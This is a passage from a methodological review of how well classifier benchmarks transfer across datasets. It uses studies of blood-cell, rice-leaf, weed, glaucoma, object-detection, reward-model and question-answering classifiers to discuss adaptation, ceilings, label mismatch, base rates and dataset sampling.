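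Sharma and Tapadiva compared ordinary and class-balanced normalisation in 18 scenarios, which combined three targets with six sets of class frequencies. Ordinary normalisation lowered the average macro-F1 in six scenarios. The class-balanced version raised it in all 18, by 0.059 on average. Its provisional labels were often wrong, which limited the gain, and true labels would have increased it to 0.098. A standard method that corrects only for the change in class frequencies made results worse in every scenario, presumably because it doesn't correct for the change of microscope.

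Those figures are averages over the 15 encoders, and the class-balanced method still made results worse in 29 of the 270 combinations of encoder and scenario. It was also unreliable in small batches. With 16 cells in normal proportions, it lowered macro-F1 in nearly half of the draws, so Sharma and Tapadiva recommend batches of at least 32 cells.

Paul (2026) found a similar problem with batch normalisation in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, which tested three networks on six transfers between three collections of leaf photographs. Paul replaced the averages stored in each network's batch normalisation layers with averages from the target images. The table shows the effect on macro-F1.

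| Network | Mean change | Transfers improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −0.119 | 0 of 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.060 | 2 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.013 | 3 of 6 |

MobileNetV2 improved slightly on average, although the paper's abstract calls the harm uniform. The harm tended to be greater when the class frequencies of the two collections differed more (rank correlation 0.62). That fits the blood-cell result, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the 18 data points come from only six transfers. Paul also suggests that networks with more batch normalisation layers suffer more, which is hard to judge from three networks.

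The rice study shows the risk of choosing a classifier by its strict score. ResNet50 transferred best before adaptation but lost the most from it. Adaptation shifted the difference between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 by 0.132 in MobileNetV2's favor, a large change for an adaptation that many users would consider harmless.

### Twenty-five labelled images of weeds

Labels don't guarantee an improvement either. Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, trained weed detectors on field photographs, then fine-tuned them on a few labelled images from another crop. The cotton and soybean images come from drone flights at the same height in the same part of Mississippi. The other two sources are CottonWeedDet12, a set of ground-level photographs, and CoFly, a small drone collection. Detectors are scored by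 average precision, from 0 to 100, and a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough.

| Trained on | Tested on | Unchanged | 5 labelled images | 25 labelled images | All target training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 84.9 |
| CoFly | Soybean | 4.1 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
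| Soybean | Cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 |
| CottonWeedDet12 | Cotton | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 43.2 |
| CoFly | Cotton | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 41.3 |

On soybean, 25 images were enough for the cotton-trained detector to beat a detector trained on all the soybean training images, which scored 76.8. On cotton, 25 images barely improved the soybean-trained detector. Fine-tuning it on all the cotton training images raised its score from 7.5 to 35.1, close to the 37.4 of a detector trained on cotton. Cotton is therefore a harder target than soybean, but that doesn't explain why 25 images helped so little. The soybean-trained detector could learn the task but needed far more labels, and its zero-adaptation score didn't indicate how many.

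Two adaptation methods that use unlabelled target images scored 50.3 and 42.8 when the cotton-trained detector moved to soybean, below the 57.8 it scored without adaptation. They helped with some other transfers. Prabhakar and colleagues used the default settings, so better tuning might have changed these results.

The adapted detectors used more target labels than the table suggests, because Prabhakar and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each that did best on a labelled validation set from the target. They chose the unchanged detectors' checkpoints on source data, so the comparison somewhat favours adaptation. They also didn't fine-tune a generic detector on the same 25 images, which would have shown how much the earlier training on weeds contributed. After 25 soybean images, the cotton-trained detector led the other two by about 15 points, which suggests that training on a closely related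 source still helped a lot.

### Ranks before and after

Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of classifiers and d is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed ones give −1.

The weed results allow a small comparison. On soybean, the three detectors stayed in the same order after fine-tuning on 25 images, so ρ is 1. The cotton-trained detector's lead over the CottonWeedDet12 one shrank from 51.8 points to 14.6, and it disappeared when both used all the target training images. On cotton, the second and third detectors swapped places after 25 images, so ρ is 0.5. They had started only 0.2 points apart, so their order could easily change. After training on all the cotton images, the detector that had led before adaptation came last,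 and ρ is −0.5.

A rank correlation gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as one at the top, but a user only needs to pick one classifier. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore use regret, the best score minus the score of the classifier someone picked. They applied it to choosing an encoder by in-domain score, but it works equally well for choosing a classifier by strict score and then adapting it. For both weed targets, the detector with the best strict score was still the best after 25 images, so regret was zero. After full training on cotton, regret was 43.2 − 35.1 = 8.1 points. Full training isn't light adaptation, though, and a user with that many labels has less reason to consult a strict leaderboard.

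In the blood-cell study, an experiment that used no target labels seems to have changed the ranking. Sharma and Tapadiva removed three directions in feature space along which the datasets differed, then retrained the linear classifiers on Acevedo. Some encoders gained much more than others. The table adds these gains to each encoder's average macro-F1 over the three targets.

| Encoder | Before | Gain | Estimated score after |
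|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three DinoBlooms | 0.545 | 0.05 at most | 0.595 at most |
| DINOv2-L | 0.486 | 0.126 | 0.612 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.472 | 0.129 | 0.601 |
| DINOv2-S | 0.462 | 0.145 | 0.607 |

Three general-purpose encoders would move from behind all the DinoBlooms to ahead of them by small margins. This estimate is rough because the scores and the gains come from separate parts of the study. The method also depends on differences between datasets, so unequal class frequencies might distort its results, as they did with ordinary normalisation. Still, gains that differ by about 0.1 between encoders are large enough to reorder most leaderboards.

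The best classifier can also depend on the adaptation method. *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* compares three sizes of GeoRSCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on aerial and satellite images. With one labelled image per class, the largest version came first under low-rank adaptation, with an average accuracy of 84.3%, but last under CoOp, which adjusts part of the text prompt instead, with 73.9%. The benchmark used each method's original settings, so CoOp may just have needed retuning for the larger network, but a user who skipped that tuning would have chosen the wrong size.

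The number of labels matters as much. In the same benchmark, Tip-Adapter, which compares new images with stored examples, was the worst of five adaptation methods with one labelled image per class and the best with 16, while TaskRes went from best to worst. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two rankings is −0.6. A strict test could not have predicted either ranking, because all five methods start from the same model, which scores 64.1% before adaptation.

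### A case where the order held

The best evidence that adaptation preserves rankings comes from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data. Participants select images and captions from a large web collection, and a fixed procedure trains a CLIP model on the selection. The benchmark then tests that model on 38 datasets without training it on them. The rank correlation between these zero-shot results and those of linear probes was above 0.99, so the zero-shot test was evidently enough to rank models of this kind.

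At the benchmark's medium scale, the models' average scores ranged from 0.09, for one trained on a random 1% of the collection, to 0.34, for one trained on the best selection. With differences this large, even fairly unequal gains from adaptation would leave most of their ranking intact. The models also share a design and training procedure and differ only in their training data, so their gains may be unusually similar.

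On a leaderboard of rival methods, by contrast, the scores are often close together, and the methods may differ in design, pretraining and the use of batch normalisation. The *DataComp* result is therefore good evidence that a strict test can separate strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that a method leading by half a point will still lead after adaptation.

The evidence is thin. Among these studies, only *DataComp* reports a rank correlation between unadapted and adapted scores, and it covers one family of models and one form of adaptation. The blood-cell study reports many rank correlations, but they compare in-domain scores with unadapted target scores. The other comparisons here come from a few published averages, with three to five competitors each. With three competitors, the rank correlation ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a perfect match occurs by chance one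 time in six.

A larger study could use existing methods, but it would need many classifiers. With 15, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.8, while with 100 the range is about 0.3 to 0.65. The 100 U-Net variants that Tang and colleagues tested would be a good starting point because they already have strict scores on unseen datasets. Researchers would have to adapt each variant with the same 10, 25 and 50 labelled images, repeat this with several random draws of images, and publish the ranking for each number of images. Until then, a user with labels would do better to shortlist several classifiers by strict score and adapt them all, rather than only the top scorer.

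## What a public target dataset can stand for

Any score on a target dataset, before or after adaptation, depends on the target as well as the classifier. A low score may mean that the classifier learned the wrong things or that nobody can classify the dataset. A high score may mean that the classifier also works elsewhere, or only that the target resembles the source.

### A dataset that no network could learn

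The glaucoma study by Rahman and colleagues includes a clear case of a doubtful target. Besides the three datasets they used for both training and testing, they tested all 45 networks on G1020, a set of 1,020 eye photographs, 296 of them labelled as glaucoma. The AUCs on G1020 ranged from 0.458 to 0.529 and averaged 0.493, which is no better than guessing. The same networks averaged 0.702 on the other datasets they had not been trained on.

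Two checks suggest that this is not a complete failure to generalise. When Rahman and colleagues trained the same five designs on G1020, the mean AUC on held-out images was only 0.523. They also calculated the cup-to-disc ratio, a standard clinical measurement, from outlines supplied with the dataset. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, so the ratio should be clearly higher in affected eyes. However, it averaged 0.469 in the glaucoma images and 0.461 in the healthy ones, and its AUC was 0.526.

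Other groups have had the same trouble. Bajwa, Singh and colleagues (2020) introduced the dataset in *G1020* and trained a network on it, keeping each patient's images together. The network flagged 19% of the glaucoma images. Only 29% of the images it flagged had glaucoma, the same share as in the whole dataset, so a flag did not make glaucoma more likely. With ORIGA, the same design found 56% of the glaucoma images, and 69% of its flags were correct. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, trained two systems on photographs from Bangladesh, and their AUCs on G1020 were 0.520 and 0.514.

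Bajwa and colleagues attribute the low scores to the realism of the images, which come from routine work at a German eye clinic and were not selected as those in most public datasets are. If they are right, the scores count against the classifiers, because a screening tool has to cope with ordinary photographs. But poor images can't be the whole explanation, because the photographs are clear enough to measure. A network that they trained on ORIGA to outline the optic disc found 97% of the discs in G1020, and an experienced ophthalmologist checked the outlines used to calculate the cup-to-disc ratios. Those ratios still hardly differ between the classes.

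The diagnosis may instead rest on information that isn't in the photograph. G1020 has one diagnosis per patient, and glaucoma can be present in only one eye, so some photographs labelled as glaucoma might show a healthy eye. Rahman and colleagues point out that their G1020 crops were loose, which left the disc small in the image, and that they didn't try the uncropped photographs. They don't claim that the labels are wrong. Several ophthalmologists could settle much of this by grading a few hundred of the images without seeing the labels. If their grades matched the labels, the problem would lie with the networks, and if not, G1020 would be a poor test of any classifier that uses only photographs.

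### A ceiling for every target

A target therefore needs an in-domain ceiling, which is the score of a comparable classifier trained on the target itself. The mean in-domain AUC in the glaucoma study was 0.913, so the average transfer gap to G1020 is 0.42, twice the 0.211 gap for the other pairs. The ceiling for G1020 is only 0.523, and a reader who didn't know this would conclude that the networks transfer worse than they do.

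Koh and colleagues measured such ceilings for several of the WILDS datasets. In the wheat photographs, for example, the plants grow more densely in some regions, so wheat heads are harder to detect there no matter what data the model was trained on.

Few targets have enough labelled examples for full training, so Koh and colleagues replaced part of the source training data with target data. This raised accuracy on the target from 49.6% to 63.3% for wheat, and from 29.9% to 39.8% for RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells. The original RxRx1 score was therefore only about 10 points below the ceiling of about 40%.

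A ceiling can change how a result looks. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which predict which of two language-model replies people would prefer. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on the original labels of three datasets about harmless replies. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Test on Anthropic Harmless | Test on PKU-SafeRLHF | Test on RAIL |
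|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The RAIL model loses about 21 points when tested on Anthropic Harmless, while the Anthropic Harmless model gains about 20 when tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. Nearly all of the difference in generalisation that these transfer gaps suggest comes from how hard the datasets are. The RAIL model scores only about 2 points below the ceiling for Anthropic Harmless, and the Anthropic Harmless model scores about 3 points above the ceiling for PKU-SafeRLHF.

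A ceiling can also be too low, as the PKU-SafeRLHF column shows. The model trained on that dataset did worse on it than either of the other models, so a careful evaluator would use the best score anyone has achieved on the dataset as the ceiling.

To compare targets, an evaluator can calculate how much of the achievable improvement over guessing a classifier keeps:

share kept = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

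For the RAIL model on Anthropic Harmless, this ratio is 20.2 / 22.5, or 0.90. For glaucoma networks tested on RIM-ONE DL, it is 0.209 / 0.432, or 0.48. For G1020, the denominator is only 0.023, which is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the ratio would be meaningless. It is best to measure the ceiling before testing the classifier, so that nobody can drop a target just because the classifier scores badly on it.

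### Labels that don't match

A ceiling doesn't show whether the source and the target use their labels in the same way, because a classifier trained on the target learns the target's labelling rules, while an unchanged classifier follows the source's.

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this matters for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. They trained the same detector on each of four datasets and tested it unchanged on the others. COCO (80 classes) and Objects365 (365 classes) contain everyday scenes. Cityscapes (8 classes) and BDD100K (10 classes) contain street scenes for driving research.

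They scored each test in two ways:

1. Closed-label scoring uses only the class names that both datasets share. It ignores predictions of any other class.
2. Open-label scoring replaces each predicted name with the target name closest in meaning, if the two are similar enough according to CLIP's text model. A detector that answers "automobile" could then get credit for a "car". The boxes stay the same.

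The table gives mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Each cross-dataset cell lists the closed-label score first and the open-label score second.

| Trained on | Test on COCO | Test on Objects365 | Test on Cityscapes | Test on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.046 → 0.082 | 0.206 → 0.235 | 0.131 → 0.160 |
| Objects365 | 0.286 → 0.322 | 0.198 | 0.268 → 0.296 | 0.103 → 0.132 |
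| Cityscapes | 0.015 → 0.030 | 0.020 → 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.025 → 0.040 |
| BDD100K | 0.019 → 0.038 | 0.102 → 0.124 | 0.275 → 0.287 | 0.298 |

Open-label scoring raised the cross-dataset score every time, but only by 0.012 to 0.036. The average rose from 0.125 to 0.148, closing about an eighth of the gap to the in-domain mean of 0.319. Detectors trained on Cityscapes were still almost useless on everyday scenes. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that differences between the images matter more than differences between the class names, at least for the hardest transfers.

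That is probably right, but the paper has some inconsistencies. For several pairs, its discussion swaps the source and target shown in the table's headings. The headings are more plausible, since BDD100K includes night and bad weather and should be a better training set for Cityscapes than Cityscapes is for BDD100K. A separate test also gives an open-label score of 0.580 for Objects365 and BDD100K, a pair that scores at most 0.132 in the main table.

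The images don't account for all of the other seven-eighths of the gap, either. Matching class names misses differences in how two datasets use the same word, or in whether their annotators boxed distant cars or ignored them. It can also count a real mistake as correct, such as calling a bus a truck.

Even when the labels match well, the scoring rule can change the measured accuracy a lot. Sourav and colleagues tested a classifier for nine eye conditions on RFMiD, a dataset that includes seven of them. When they restricted its predictions to those seven, accuracy was 0.809. When they allowed all nine and counted any prediction outside the seven as an error, accuracy was 0.638. The second figure is closer to what a clinician would see, because a clinician doesn't know in advance which diseases won't turn up.

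They also found an easy way to check labels without an expert, by searching for identical photographs with different diagnoses. In their training dataset, 942 of the 5,318 images belonged to groups of such photographs. In 167 of those groups, the labels included both glaucoma and healthy. Evaluators could run the same search on a target dataset before using it.

### Targets that share the source's shortcuts

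A high score on a target is weak evidence if the source's shortcuts also work there, as the newswire's house style did when Verma tested news classifiers on later articles. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well different targets expose this problem in question-answering models, which copy an answer out of a passage.

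Their design had three steps:

1. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset, and ranked them by their scores on each of five other datasets.
2. They ranked the same models by how little they relied on five known shortcuts. One is to choose an answer that is close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it could solve and those it couldn't, and measured how much accuracy dropped on the second group.
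3. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset used to rank the models | τ with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself (in-domain) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

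A τ of 0.81 means the two rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 55%, barely more than chance. An ordinary in-domain test would have been a better guide than NaturalQuestions or SearchQA to which model depended least on these shortcuts.

With only ten models, the differences among the top four rows could easily be noise, but the difference between 0.81 and 0.09 is probably real. Larger models also tend to score higher everywhere and rely less on shortcuts, so part of each correlation may reflect size. Even when the overall correlation is high, the model that scores best may not be the one that relies least on shortcuts. T5-Large came first on NewsQA, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.7% when a shortcut didn't work, compared with 3.6% for the least dependent model.

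Štefánik and colleagues then trained a model on each of the datasets and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. The shortcuts evidently work in several of these datasets, so a model that uses them could even score higher on a new target. TriviaQA was one of the worst datasets for training but the best for exposing shortcuts, so a dataset's value for one purpose doesn't predict its value for the other. The researchers suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions did badly as tests because of their unusual formats, which may mean they test how well a model handles the format.

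This study covers only shortcuts that were already known. A simple check for these is to build a classifier that uses only the shortcut and run it on the target. If that classifier does well, a high score on the target can't show that another classifier has avoided the shortcut.

### How common the positives are

Even an honest score on a well-labelled target can mislead people about how a classifier will perform in use, because public datasets usually contain far more positives than real life does. Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, depends on the base rate p, the share of cases that are positive:

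precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.841. In a balanced test of 10,000 people, it flags 4,205 of the 5,000 positives and 795 of the 5,000 negatives, so its precision is 84%. If only 1% of the 10,000 are positive, it flags 84 of the 100 positives and 1,574 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision is about 5%.

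The table shows the same classifier's precision at other base rates. The first base rate comes from the Hillel Yaffe Glaucoma Dataset, which is part of the glaucoma screening benchmark *Beyond Accuracy*. REFUGE is another public glaucoma dataset.

| Setting | Positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hillel Yaffe Glaucoma Dataset | 73% | 94% |
| ACRIMA | 56% | 87% |
| REFUGE, labelled photographs | 10% | 37% |
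| Screening for glaucoma | 3.5% | 16% |
| A rarer condition | 1% | 5% |

Balanced accuracy is 0.841 in every row, and the AUC wouldn't change either. Researchers use these measures to compare datasets with different base rates, but they don't show what share of positive results are false alarms. Rahman and colleagues calculate that the real glaucoma networks, with a new threshold, would have a precision of only about 6% at a screening prevalence of 3.5%.

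Balanced test sets also have too few negatives to show whether a classifier is good enough for screening. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.841, specificity must be at least about 0.992 for half the alarms to be correct. ACRIMA has 309 healthy images. A classifier that made no mistakes on them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1% (the usual 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of images), which is above the 0.8% that this specificity allows. The attack-only datasets in the prompt-attack study can't be used to measure false alarms.

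Readers can put their own base rate into the formula, but they must assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Public datasets often leave out doubtful cases, which makes them easier to classify than a clinic's patients. PAPILA, a Spanish glaucoma dataset, labels 68 of its 488 images as "suspect", and Sourav and colleagues excluded those from their test. Excluding them is reasonable when the question is glaucoma or no glaucoma, but a clinic has to assess doubtful patients too, and only a local test includes them in their usual proportion.

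### Datasets as the sample

Most studies use few target datasets. Of eleven glaucoma studies listed in the systematic review *Deep Learning in Glaucoma Detection and Progression Prediction*, ten used one to four test datasets and one used twelve. Four of the eleven had no external test.

Images in one dataset share cameras, graders and a local patient population. Adding more of them makes the score on that dataset more precise but reveals little about the score on another. For a claim about new datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets tested. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals cover variation between training runs but not between datasets.

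Sourav and colleagues combined three general eye-disease networks with a specialist network that examines only the optic disc, and compared the combination with the general networks alone. The table gives the combination's gain in balanced accuracy for detecting glaucoma.

| Target | Images | Gain in points | 95% interval, from resampling images or patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUGE | 800 | 7.4 | 5.1 to 9.5 |
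| G1020 | 1,019 | 3.1 | 0.2 to 5.9 |
| ORIGA | 650 | 2.1 | 0.8 to 3.4 |
| PAPILA | 420 | 2.0 | −2.8 to 6.3 |

The gain on each of the other three targets was well below 5 points, the least a reader might expect from the REFUGE result alone. Treating the four datasets as the sample gives a mean gain of about 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.7. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the datasets are a random sample of the places where people might use the classifier. The gain on G1020 is also suspect, because the AUC there was at chance for both systems and didn't improve.

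### People who respond to the classifier

A fixed dataset records how people behaved before the classifier existed, and adding more datasets wouldn't solve this problem. It matters much more for prompt attacks than for eye photographs, because attackers can respond to a detector, whereas a classifier doesn't change how glaucoma looks. If a detector stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure.

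Less determined people can adapt too. Verma's news classifiers relied largely on house style, so a publisher of fake news could probably fool them by copying the way the newswire attributes quotations. No public dataset collected before publishers started doing this would reveal the weakness. To measure it, someone has to attack the finished classifier and keep changing the attack.

### What several targets can rule out

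Supporters of public benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't have to represent the whole world to be useful. A single low score disproves the claim that a classifier works everywhere, if the ceiling is high and the labels match. Detectors trained on Cityscapes scored 0.015 on COCO, where the ceiling is 0.376, and no plausible relabelling would close that gap.

Several targets can also support a rough prediction. If n targets and the next one were all random draws from the same population, the chance that the next one would give the lowest score would be 1 / (n + 1). That is 50% after one target, 20% after four and 7% after thirteen. Hemelings and colleagues used the most targets of any study in the review, thirteen by Sourav and colleagues' count, and their AUCs ranged from 0.854 to 0.987. An AUC below 0.85 at a similar clinic would therefore be somewhat surprising. However, public datasets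 aren't random draws, and two that share a source provide less evidence than two independent ones.

The targets should differ from the source and from each other in ways that matter for the intended use, such as camera, country and case selection. Researchers should choose them in advance. Otherwise, a team could test four targets and report only the 7.4-point gain. Sourav and colleagues chose REFUGE as their main target, wrote down the measure and the success criterion, and locked the file before computing any predictions for REFUGE. They also named the other three datasets in the plan and reported all the results.

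The clearest finding was that source thresholds failed on all four targets. A threshold set for 90% specificity on the source data gave 26% on REFUGE. Results from four datasets can't predict the specificity at the next hospital, but they are enough to show that nobody should install this classifier there with its original threshold.
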